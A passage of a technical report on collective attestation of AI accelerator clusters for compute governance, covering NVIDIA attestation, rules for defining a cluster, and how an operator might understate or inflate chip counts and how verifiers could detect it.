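# Collective attestation of GPU clusters and their interconnect topology

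## What a cluster attestation has to prove

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of machine learning. Most accelerators in use are graphics processing units (GPUs). Companies train their largest AI models on clusters, in which tens of thousands of accelerators work on one model at the same time and pass results to each other over very fast links. Recent accelerators contain a secret key, which they can use to sign a statement about their identity and the firmware they run. The signed statement is called an attestation, the device that produces it is the attester, and the remote party that checks the signature is the verifier.

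Collective attestation, also known as swarm attestation, is a protocol that attests many devices together. For an AI cluster, it would let thousands of accelerators jointly prove that they belong to one cluster, how many there are, and which of them share high-bandwidth links. The verifier is a regulator, treaty body or other party that the cluster's operator does not control. The operator is the company or state that runs the cluster, and it may want to mislead the verifier. Chip makers designed attestation for a customer who rents a GPU in a distant data centre and wants to know that it is genuine before sending it private data.

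### How one accelerator attests

The usual names for the roles come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. An attester produces evidence about itself, and a verifier appraises that evidence against a policy. A relying party then uses the verdict to make a decision, such as whether to release a file. The verifier also needs an endorser, which vouches for the device's ability to sign evidence securely, and a reference value provider, which publishes the measurements that an unmodified device should show. The manufacturer typically fills both of these roles, as NVIDIA does for its network products (NVIDIA, *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*). A regulator checking a cluster would probably be both verifier and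 relying party.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) traces the procedure on NVIDIA's own GPUs. With the nonce added, it runs as follows:

1. At manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a device identity key into the chip and issues a certificate for it (a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain device).
2. When the GPU starts, unchangeable code in the chip loads and authenticates the firmware. The GPU mixes its fused secret with measurements of that firmware, which are cryptographic hashes, and derives a second key from the mixture, the attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
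3. The verifier fetches a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver on the host computer. A tampered driver could supply a false root, so the verifier substitutes its own copy. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.
4. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and the GPU returns a signed report that includes the nonce, 64 measurement records, and the versions of the driver and firmware.
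5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, checks the signatures on them, and compares the measurements with the permitted values. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

NVIDIA also offers a remote verification service. An outside party that uses it relies on NVIDIA for both the certificates and the verification result, which a treaty body might not like.

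The nonce stops the operator from replaying an old report, but it shows only that the signature is recent. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, a device may have recorded the values long before it signed them, for instance when it booted.

The results listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* cover the nonce, the hardware model, a unique identifier, the driver and firmware versions, the status of the certificates, and whether secure boot and the debugging facilities are on. They include no field for the chip's location, its owner or the cluster it works in. The closest thing is an optional list of the interfaces between the GPU and its switches, which matters for the rack-level attestation products now on sale. For a request that covers several devices, NVIDIA returns one token per device and an overall token, and an overall pass covers only the devices included in the request.

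### From chip to cluster

In NVIDIA's GB200 generation, for example, each server holds four GPUs and two CPUs. A rack holds 18 of these servers and nine trays of switches, which connect all 72 GPUs to each other over NVLink. NVLink is NVIDIA's scale-up link, a very fast connection between accelerators within a server or rack. NVIDIA puts the rack's total NVLink bandwidth at 130 terabytes per second, or about 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU.

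Traffic to other racks uses the scale-out network, InfiniBand or Ethernet, which is much slower than NVLink. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200* lists 72 InfiniBand ports of 400 gigabits per second in each rack, so each GPU gets 50 gigabytes per second to other racks. That is 1/36 of its NVLink bandwidth, or 1/18 if the 130 terabytes per second counts both directions, as NVLink figures usually do. Engineers therefore plan training jobs to keep the heaviest exchanges inside the rack. A cluster's topology is the map of which devices connect to which, and at what bandwidth.

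From here on, this report uses a cluster of 1,400 of these racks as its worked example. The cluster has 100,800 accelerators in 25,200 servers, and 12,600 switch trays. The accelerators form about 5.08 billion pairs, of which about 3.6 million, or 0.07%, are in the same rack and share its NVLink switches.

The cluster in the worked example is invented, but it resembles a real one. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a Meta cluster of 83,000 GB200 GPUs in five buildings, with a 150-megawatt power supply. Its scale-out network has three levels of switches, and a separate Ethernet network carries general traffic. Meta spreads each 72-GPU NVLink group over two racks, because that layout allows 800 gigabits per second of scale-out bandwidth per GPU instead of 400. An inspector who multiplied the number of racks by 72 would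 therefore get twice the true number of GPUs. In the worked example, each rack holds one NVLink group, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

No component in such a cluster has a built-in view of the whole. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, and that a server's processor has access to its local interfaces but may have no information about the global topology. Management software does assemble the full map, but it runs on the operator's machines and provides the map to the operator.

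### Four claims

People who speak of "attesting a cluster" can mean any of four things. They need different evidence. Suppose the operator hands over a device register, the list of device identities that it declares as members of the cluster. For the worked example, the claims are:

- Membership: every device that reports is a genuine accelerator and works in this cluster.
- Count: there are at least 100,800 of them.
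- Links: the 72 accelerators of each declared rack share scale-up links.
- Completeness: no accelerator that belongs to the cluster is missing from the register.

Evidence from more devices can strengthen the claims about membership, count and links. Completeness is harder to prove because it concerns devices that send no evidence.

A tiny case shows how little follows from reports that are each valid. An operator declares four accelerators in one server, joined by NVLink, and nothing else. The verifier sends out four nonces and receives four reports. Every signature, certificate and measurement passes. Any of the following arrangements could lie behind that result:

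| What the operator really has | Which claim is false |
|---|---|
| Four accelerators in one server, as declared | None |
| Two in the server, and two in another firm's data centre, with a host that relays the nonces and reports | Membership |
| Three in the server, one of which answers twice | Count |
| Two in one server and two in another, with only Ethernet between them | Links |
| Four in one server, with two more on the same NVLink switch that nobody listed | Completeness |

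The verifier can detect a chip that answered twice by comparing the reports' unique identifiers, which already goes beyond checking each report by itself. This comparison does not expose relayed, separated or unlisted chips. Without the optional list of switch interfaces, the reports in those cases could contain exactly what they would contain in the honest case. The four valid reports establish that genuine chips with approved firmware signed them after the nonces were sent.

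Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that checks laptops before letting them onto its network. The company may want to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The manufacturer's endorsement helps authenticate a laptop but doesn't show who owns it. GPUs have the same problem on a larger scale, because NVIDIA's root certificate is used to authenticate its GPUs wherever they are.

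Their architecture does allow for groups. It defines a composite device, such as a large router with many slots. In such a device, one lead attester gathers evidence from the other parts, adds evidence about the layout of the whole, and passes everything to the verifier. A GPU cluster fits this description well enough. But the verifier has to trust the lead attester about the layout, and the obvious lead attester in a cluster is a host computer that the operator controls.

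Encrypted links do not prove how a cluster's GPUs are connected either. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes servers with several GPUs from the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. The hardware encrypts NVLink traffic, and a remote check combines a GPU report with a signed statement from the host processor. This protects the customer's data from eavesdroppers, but a verifier who wants a map of 1,400 racks still has to learn which GPU is at each end of each link.

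### Why an outsider would want to know

Suppose regulators require developers to report how much computation a training run used. Even if each accelerator can sign an accurate meter reading, the total will be too low if the developer leaves some accelerators off the list. O'Gara and colleagues argue that unless the regulator knows how the developer configured the cluster and which devices it included, the developer can report selectively and conceal part of its training.

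Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. Suppose the example cluster uses 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train a model, spread evenly across its 1,400 racks, and the operator leaves 280 of those racks off the register. The readings from the other 1,120 racks are all accurate, but they total only 0.96 × 10^25 operations, so the run appears to fall below the threshold.

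Such a check would be new. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the compute rules of the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States (whose order was revoked in January 2025) and found that all three relied on figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical way to confirm them.

Which of the four claims matter depends on what the outsider fears. A government worried about smuggling wants evidence that the 100,800 chips it allowed a buyer to import are still with that buyer. The buyer has a reason to overstate what it holds, so membership and count are enough, and a chip missing from the register hurts only the buyer. Under a cap on training, the operator gains by looking small, so "at least 100,800" is of very little use without completeness. Rules that limit how many accelerators may work together at high bandwidth also depend on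 the link claim.

Inspectors could count the racks instead. Ansari rates on-site inspection as deployable today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Attestation is useful mainly between visits, when an operator could move or recable racks.

It would also leave a large part of the problem to others, because a complete register for one cluster does not help locate chips elsewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement of an AI agreement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, steering new chips into monitored facilities, and finding undeclared facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, had identified facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

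Even on a known site, a register shows which machines exist but not what they compute. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps that record a hash of everything entering or leaving a data centre of about 100,000 accelerators, so that an auditor can later look for undeclared work. The paper leaves undeclared hardware out of scope, so a cluster attestation would have to cover it.

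### What the operator can do

The adversary throughout is the operator. It owns the buildings, lays the cables, and controls the host computers, including their operating systems and drivers. It also runs the network that carries the verifier's messages to the accelerators. It can therefore choose which devices receive a nonce and drop, delay or forward any message. It can also recable the hall an hour before a check and again an hour after, and buy more genuine chips.

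We assume the adversary cannot extract a key from a device, produce a device's signature without that device, or load altered firmware without changing the measurements. We also assume the manufacturer issues certificates honestly and keeps its own keys safe. Device keys are treated as secure from here on unless stated otherwise.

Commercial attestation is designed for a customer who distrusts the data centre. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* describes a procedure in which the verifier is a program inside the customer's protected virtual machine. An AI company that trains on its own cluster is both the customer and the data centre, so a regulator cannot rely on a verifier running on the company's machines unless the regulator can also check the verifier.

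Assuming that the keys are safe is optimistic, because the operator possesses every device in the cluster, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible. Ansari sees a substantial but narrowing gap between the attestation now on sale and attestation that would withstand a state with physical access to the chips. Safe keys are still a good starting assumption, because every deception in the table of four accelerators works without breaking a key.

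## Deciding which machines count as one cluster

The membership and completeness claims are both about accelerators that belong to the cluster, so the operator and the verifier first have to agree on how to decide which ones belong. A rule could define the cluster as the machines in one building or site, the machines whose connections exceed some bandwidth, or the chips that work on one training job. The choice matters a great deal when a developer builds several halls and joins them with fibre, as large developers now do, but it hardly matters for a company that trains its models in a single hall.

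Suppose the example cluster's 1,400 racks stand in four buildings on one plot of land, with 350 racks and 25,200 accelerators in each. Within a building, every accelerator connects to other racks through a port of 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). The operator chooses how much capacity to install between the buildings.

### A building or a site

Buildings are easy to see from outside. Epoch AI used satellite and drone images, a model of cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre near Atlanta has 636 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates its computing capacity at 769,000 "H100-equivalents", a common unit based on NVIDIA's H100, an older accelerator.

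Inspectors can also use a building as the boundary and guard it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a system for checking an agreement between rival states, takes this approach. In its design, the parties continuously monitor the facility's outside perimeter, everyone who enters or leaves, and the cabling of the verifier's own sensors. Attestation can't replace this monitoring, because an accelerator's signed report has no field for the accelerator's location.

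If a rule defines a cluster as the machines in one building, an operator can avoid it by putting some of the racks next door. Fibre between neighbouring buildings works about as well as fibre within one, and the Meta cluster described earlier occupies five buildings without any intent to evade a rule. Defining the cluster by site instead would cover neighbouring buildings on the same site, but an operator could still rent space just outside it or have a subsidiary buy the neighbouring plot.

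The White House's July 2025 executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* defines a data centre project as "a facility that requires greater than 100 megawatts (MW) of new load" for AI. The order speeds up permits, so in this case a builder benefits from exceeding the threshold. At the Meta cluster's power per GPU, each of the four example buildings would need about 46 megawatts and the whole site about 182, so the project qualifies only if the four buildings count as one facility.

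### Machines joined above a bandwidth

A rule can define clusters by how devices are connected, regardless of which room or building they are in. It uses a graph with a node for every accelerator, network card and switch, and an edge for every link, labelled with the link's bandwidth. Removing every edge at or below a chosen bandwidth threshold leaves one or more connected components. Two devices are in the same component if a path of remaining edges connects them. Each component that contains accelerators is a cluster.

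The result depends heavily on the threshold. If the rule counts only connections of more than 1,000 Gbit/s per accelerator, it keeps NVLink but drops the network between racks, and the example becomes 1,400 clusters of 72 accelerators each. A threshold of 100 Gbit/s merges the racks in each building into one cluster. A very low threshold puts two unrelated companies in the same cluster if both have fast lines to the same internet exchange, so the rule also has to specify whose network counts, or what kind of network.

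It has to say how to add up links, too. If it looks at links one at a time, an operator can put fifty links of exactly 100 Gbit/s between two buildings, for a total of 5,000 Gbit/s, without having a single link over 100. The remedy is to sum the capacity of all links that cross from one group of machines, S, to another group, T:

C(S, T) = sum of the bandwidths of all links between S and T

Even this sum can mislead. At a threshold of 100 Gbit/s, a single 400 Gbit/s link merges two buildings into one component. Shared among 25,200 accelerators, that link gives each about 0.016 Gbit/s to the other building, compared with 400 Gbit/s inside its own. Dividing C(S, T) by the number of accelerators in the smaller group gives a more informative measure, which would distinguish a thin connection from two halls that work as one machine.

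Bandwidth is measurable in principle, from the rated speed of the ports, the cabling, or a throughput test. But an operator can set a fast port to a low speed or unplug a fibre on the day of the check. A bandwidth rule is much harder to evade if it counts all installed capacity, including unused fibre.

### Chips that work on one job

If the aim is to limit training, the obvious choice is to count the chips used to train one model. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations similarly applies to the computation used to train a model, wherever the chips were.

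A job is harder to observe than a building or a cable because it exists in software, and the records of which chips ran it are on the operator's machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses devices that intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared use, but says these methods still need substantial research. It covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months, and it treats the search for "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" as a separate task from accounting for known data centres.

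An operator can make a job look smaller by stopping the run, saving the model and starting a "new" job from the saved copy on other machines. It can also leave accelerators that only generate training data for the model out of its count. A rule that groups machines by job has to cover both cases and specify the period over which machines are counted.

### Two wordings

The United States had a legal definition of a computing cluster for a little over a year. Executive Order 14110, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), required anyone with a large cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical conditions. Until then, the duty applied to any cluster that met all of these:

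- its machines are "physically co-located in a single datacenter";
- they are "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s";
- their "theoretical maximum computing capacity" for AI training is 10^20 operations per second, whether on integers or on floating-point numbers.

The same test applied to clusters that foreign customers of US cloud companies used to train large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

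Machines are "transitively connected" if they belong to the same connected component of the network, so if A connects to B and B to C, then A and C count as connected. Because a cluster had to meet every condition, an operator could avoid the definition by failing any one of them. Two data centres on opposite sides of a road were two clusters, regardless of the links between them. Links of exactly 100 Gbit/s, a standard Ethernet speed, were not "over 100 Gbit/s", at least if the condition is read as applying to each link separately.

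The order also did not specify the numerical precision of the operations. A GB200 GPU can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. In our example, one building of 25,200 GPUs therefore has a capacity of 6.3 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, which is below the threshold, and 1.26 × 10^20 at 8 bits, which is above it. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the higher figure, but an operator's lawyers might argue for the lower one.

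A much stricter definition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which every "covered chip cluster" must be in a declared and monitored facility. The term means "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" that has "aggregate effective computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents". Chips form a networked cluster if they meet at least one of these conditions:

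- they are "physically co-located";
- their "inter-node aggregate bandwidth", which means "the sum of bandwidth between distinct hosts/chassis", is greater than 25 Gbit/s;
- they are "networked to perform workloads together".

The draft joins its conditions with "or" where the executive order used "and". An operator that slows the line between two distant halls to 20 Gbit/s is therefore still covered if the halls share a workload, though the verifier would need evidence about the workload to prove it. Because the draft sums bandwidth, an operator also can't avoid the threshold by splitting a connection into many slower links. However, the draft doesn't say which hosts to sum over. The total for a whole set of machines would exceed 25 Gbit/s even if one hall had no cable to the others. The test would work better if it applied to the total bandwidth between two groups of machines, for every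 way of dividing the set in two.

Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, and they would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, the draft's limit for a training run. The draft lists a single GB200 rack as an example of a covered cluster. One four-GPU server from that rack is equivalent to about 10 H100s, which is below the 16-H100 threshold, so an operator might separate its servers to avoid the rule. Under a separate clause, parties may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips to evade this requirement". This clause is more useful in a legal dispute than in an inspection, because measurements cannot show why somebody moved a server.

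### Training across several sites

How much the single-datacenter condition would miss depends on how well training works over long distances. Microsoft has linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart, and designed them to run single AI workloads across sites, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says a wide-area network of dedicated fibre-optic cables connects them. The Atlanta site opened in October 2025, and TechInformed reports that Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fibre for the network in a year. A signal needs at least 5.6 milliseconds to cover 1,100 kilometres of fibre, so the two sites can't exchange small messages as quickly as neighbouring racks. Inside the Wisconsin site, the networks between racks run at 800 Gbit/s, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI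 datacenter*.

Epoch AI estimates the Wisconsin site's capacity at 8.82 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second, almost nine times the threshold in the executive order. Wisconsin and Atlanta would have counted as two clusters under the order's wording, regardless of how much fibre Microsoft laid between them, but would count as one under the MIRI draft.

Smaller customers can now buy something similar. In October 2026, WhiteFibre began selling access to two data centres, 83 kilometres apart, as one logical GPU cluster. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* that the company joins them with 12 strands of dark fibre, spare fibre that a customer lights with its own equipment.

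These systems overcome distance with dedicated fibre. Another approach is to send less data. In conventional data-parallel training, each group of accelerators holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After every step, the groups exchange gradients, which are proposed adjustments to every parameter of the model. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, lets each group (a "learner") train alone for H steps. The learner then shares only the difference between its parameters before and after those steps. With M learners, the combined change is

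Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_m before − θ_m after),

where θ_m stands for the parameters of learner m. A second optimisation step applies Δ to the shared model. This divides the total traffic by H. Later versions also cut the peak traffic, by splitting the model into fragments and sending them at different times.

Google's newest version is the subject of Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. It divides the model into 24 fragments and sends one at each step, so each fragment goes out once every 24 steps. A central program merges the fragments without waiting for slow or broken learners. Google simulated how much bandwidth a model of 5 billion parameters would need between two data centres, if each step takes one second and the chips are to spend 90% of their time computing:

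| Method | Bandwidth needed |
|---|---|
| Conventional data-parallel training | 104 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit values | 1.7 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit values | 0.43 Gbit/s |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also tested the method in practice, training a model of 12 billion parameters across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation, but this comparison favours the new method because the conventional run wasn't given the extra bandwidth that a serious project would have reserved for it. The bandwidth figure matters more to a verifier than the speedup.

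The resulting models are about as good as conventional ones. At 9 billion parameters, the largest size for which Douillard and colleagues report the comparison, they averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, against 67.8 for conventional models, and 55.3 on image benchmarks, against 56.2. Compression has a limit, however. In a smaller model, sending 4-bit values raised the error measure by 0.09%, but sending 2-bit values raised it by 32%.

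In the simulations, the bandwidth needed is inversely proportional to step length. If it also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a rough calculation is possible for a 500-billion-parameter model trained with five-second steps across the four example buildings. Conventional training would need about 3,000 Gbit/s between buildings, while Decoupled DiLoCo would need about 50 Gbit/s with 16-bit values and 12 Gbit/s with 4-bit values. The 50 Gbit/s figure is below the executive order's threshold of 100 Gbit/s, and the 12 Gbit/s figure is below MIRI's threshold of 25 Gbit/s. It is unclear whether quality would hold up at that size, but a verifier shouldn't rely on it dropping.

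The method also makes it harder to tell which machines belong to the same job. Learners normally communicate only through the central program, which runs on ordinary processors, so a verifier who mapped only the traffic between accelerators would see several separate jobs. Learners can also join and leave during a run. In one experiment, Google raised their number from 4 to 16 for part of a run, which cut the training time by 38%. A verifier who counted the chips in use on a single day could therefore miss three quarters of the chips used in the run.

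*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that a verifier should focus on tracking chips rather than data centres, partly because distributed training will let many data centres act as one. It adds that a state trying to hide a large training run might spread it over sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so even fairly small data centres may need monitoring.

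### Counting the four buildings

The table gives the number of clusters in the example under each rule. It assumes that every pair of buildings has its own direct connection, which the operator can build in one of four ways. The rows for the executive order treat the whole site as a single datacenter.

| Rule | One 5 Gbit/s link | One 50 Gbit/s link | Four 100 Gbit/s links | One 400 Gbit/s link |
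|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each building is a cluster | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The site is a cluster | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Over 1,000 Gbit/s per accelerator | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Any single link over 100 Gbit/s | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Summed links over 25 Gbit/s | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One job, if all four buildings train one model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Executive Order 14110, 16-bit operations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
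| Executive Order 14110, 8-bit operations | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Depending on the definition, the same 100,800 accelerators make up anything from no reportable cluster to 1,400 clusters. Under the executive order, four 100 Gbit/s links give a different result from one 400 Gbit/s link, even though they carry the same amount of data. If each building counts as a separate datacenter, the number of clusters under the order is zero at 16-bit precision and four at 8-bit precision, regardless of the links. The count makes little difference under the MIRI draft, because a single rack already exceeds the limit and the whole site needs monitoring however it is divided. The count would matter a lot under a cap on cluster size.

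Because connection is transitive, a single cable can change the number of clusters. Suppose the buildings stand in a row, and three 400 Gbit/s links join each one to the next, making one cluster of 100,800 GPUs. If the operator unplugs the middle link, it must report two clusters of 50,400 GPUs, each with 1.26 × 10^20 16-bit operations per second. If it unplugs the other two links as well, it has nothing to report at 16 bits, although the buildings could still train a model together over a slower line.

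### What the operator has to declare

No single boundary works for every rule, so it is safer for the operator to declare the facts a verifier needs to work out the boundary. The reports under Executive Order 14110 would have fallen well short of this, because they would have given a cluster's existence, location and total computing power, which don't identify any device that a verifier could challenge.

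The register in the MIRI draft comes much closer. It lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available, and their "associated interconnects". Parties must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before they move any chips. For collective attestation, a declaration would need to state:

- **Rule:** the definition and threshold that apply, including how to sum links and which numerical precision to use.
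- **Devices:** the identity of every accelerator, in a form that matches its attestation certificate, with its model, server, rack and building. Switches need entries too, and so do any ordinary servers that merge model updates.
- **Links:** the device and port at each end of every link, and its rated speed, even if the operator has set the port to run more slowly.
- **Exits:** every cable that leaves the site, with its capacity and the place where it ends, including unused fibre.
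- **Jobs:** for each large training job, the devices that took part, at this site or any other, and when each one joined and left.
- **Period:** the dates and times for which all of this holds.

Each entry has to be specific enough that a verifier could show it to be false. "About 100,000 GPUs, connected at high speed" is compatible with almost anything a verifier might find. The example operator declares all four buildings in one register, with 100,800 named accelerators, 72 to a rack, and six links of 400 Gbit/s between the buildings.

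## Counting distinct chips

The example operator has listed 100,800 accelerators in its register. To check whether that many exist, a verifier can try to establish a lower bound by showing that N reports came from at least N different real accelerators. This bound does not show how many accelerators the operator has left off the register.

Suppose the manufacturer gives every accelerator its own key and certifies each key once, and no key ever leaves its chip. A valid signature on a fresh nonce then proves that one particular chip took part. If the verifier finds N different identities among the valid reports, at least N chips took part.

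The same problem arises in peer-to-peer networks, where one participant can forge many identities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this attack its name and proved that it is always possible without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. For GPUs, the manufacturer is that authority. But a state that buys from its own national chip maker could have the company certify chips that don't exist, and checking signatures would not expose them.

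### Enrolling a device

Enrolment turns the operator's list into entries that the verifier has checked. For each accelerator, it could go like this:

1. The operator submits the accelerator's device identity certificate, with its model and position.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, checks the report and the certificates, and confirms that they name the same device as the entry.
3. The verifier searches for that identity in the rest of the register and in the registers of other clusters.
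4. Inspectors watch the accelerator answer in its rack, or watch a random sample do so. If the scheme uses physical fingerprints, they record one now.
5. The verifier signs the entry.

Signing the register would take little computing time. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, built a similar register for server processors, in which an organisation signs a certificate for each chip's permanent identifier. Issuing a certificate took at most 7.1 milliseconds, and at that rate one computer could sign 100,800 entries in about 12 minutes. The inspectors would need far longer, but their work is worthwhile because, as *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (2026) points out, a protected key mainly identifies the container that holds it, not the complete device around it. Such keys cannot guarantee that each identity is a separate machine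 unless the construction is tamper-resistant and others can audit the enrolment.

The duplicate check should compare device identity keys, which are permanent, rather than attestation keys. An NVIDIA GPU's attestation key depends partly on its firmware, so it changes when the GPU loads different firmware. If the verifier counted attestation keys, an operator could have one GPU report twice, switching it to another approved firmware version in between, and the verifier would count it as two GPUs.

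The register also needs a fixed unit of counting. A B200, the type of GPU in the example cluster, consists of two dies (pieces of silicon) in one package, so an operator that counted dies could truthfully declare 201,600, twice the number of GPUs.

### How an operator inflates the count

Suppose the operator secretly sells 20,800 accelerators after enrolment but wants to keep showing 100,800. If some of the remaining 80,000 answer twice under their own identities, the verifier can easily find the duplicates by sorting the identities.

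Copied keys are a bigger problem. If the operator copied the keys of the 20,800 chips before selling them, the verifier still receives reports under 100,800 different identities, all with valid certificates. The operator doesn't need GPUs to sign the extra reports, because an ordinary computer can sign them with the copied keys.

The buyers could also lend their reports by letting the operator forward the nonces to the chips it sold. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this kind of borrowing in *TEE.fail*, where they presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, listed binding separate components to prevent relay and substitution among the open problems for rack-scale systems. With lent reports, the lower bound still holds because 100,800 real chips signed, but the membership claim is false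 because about a fifth of those chips are now used by somebody else. The register limits who can lend reports, since a forwarded report identifies the chip that signed it and only enrolled chips will pass. If the buyers enrol the same chips in their own register, the search across registers will find the duplicates.

Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, calculated how much an attacker saves when one device can support several identities. Let K be the price of a device, c the extra cost of each identity, and m the number of identities that one device can support. A defender who assumes one device per identity overestimates the attacker's cost by a factor of up to

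(K + c) / (K/m + c).

If, for illustration, a chip costs $30,000 and each identity costs $5,000 to obtain, an operator that runs four identities on one chip spends $50,000, while the verifier expects it to have spent $140,000, or 2.8 times as much. Limiting each device to one identity makes the two amounts equal, at no extra cost to honest participants.

### Keeping every chip busy

The first defence against copied keys is to store each key where only the chip can read it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) report in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that only one security processor inside an NVIDIA GPU can access the identity key. A verifier who doubts that this is enough can add a test for which a copied key is no help, such as a task that occupies a whole accelerator for a set time.

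Douceur described tests based on storage and computation. In the storage version, the verifier sends each participant a large amount of unique, incompressible data and later asks for excerpts. This would be slow for a GPU cluster. A B200 has about 191 gigabytes of memory, so filling all 100,800 would mean sending 19 petabytes, which would take about 18 days over a line of 100 gigabits per second. The verifier could instead send each accelerator a short random seed. The accelerator would expand the seed until it filled the memory, then pass over the whole memory 1,000 times, starting each pass from the result of the previous one. Each device needs a different seed, so that work done for one answer is useless for another.

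*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports that a B200 read its memory at up to 6,986 gigabytes per second. At that rate, 1,000 passes take about 27 seconds, and a chip that answers for two identities needs about 55 seconds, even if expanding the seeds takes no time. More generally, if the fastest chip the operator could own needs t seconds per task and the deadline is D seconds, one chip can finish at most ⌊D/t⌋ tasks (D/t rounded down), so N correct answers require at least N/⌊D/t⌋ chips.

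The table shows what the operator with 80,000 chips and all 100,800 keys can get away with.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Nonces only | All 100,800 entries pass |
| 27-second task, one building at a time | All 100,800 pass |
| 27-second task, random sample of 1,000 entries | All 1,000 pass |
| 27-second task, all entries at once, 60-second deadline | All 100,800 pass |
| 27-second task, all entries at once, 40-second deadline | 80,000 pass |

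When the verifier tests one building at a time, the operator needs only 25,200 free chips to answer, and can use the same ones for the next building. Douceur proved more generally that if the verifier does not test all identities simultaneously, one participant can present any number of them, because it can reuse its resources after each test. Sampling, which saves effort in most inspections, fails for the same reason. If the sample includes a missing chip, the operator can have a chip outside the sample do its task.

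Douceur also showed that a participant with ρ times the resources of the weakest one can present ρ identities, so one fast chip can pass for several slow ones. A GB200 GPU is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so one hidden GB200 GPU could answer for two of the H100s in a register. The test therefore proves only that the operator has a certain amount of computing capacity. That may satisfy a regulator who limits training, but a government tracking exported chips needs the actual number of chips.

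A 40-second test every week takes up less than 0.01% of a cluster's time, but the operator also has to save its training job, clear the memory and load everything back. The test also doesn't show where a chip is, because chips abroad can do the task as well as chips in the hall, with only a brief interruption for whoever lends them.

### Physical fingerprints

Measurement can also tell chips apart, because no two leave the factory exactly alike. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) used small speed differences between the execution units of a graphics chip to distinguish devices of identical design.

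In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay applied the idea to GPUs that customers rent in the cloud. A GPU's processing units, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), sit at different distances from the parts of the memory system, so the same read takes longer from some SMs than from others. Their program places one block of work on every SM and lets only one block use the memory at a time. For different regions of memory, each block times a chain of reads in which every read has to finish before the next can start. The result is a latency map, a table of delays with a row for each SM and a column for each region. Another program reduces the raw timings to summary statistics and hashes them, together with the code and settings, into a small certificate that a verifier can check without a GPU.

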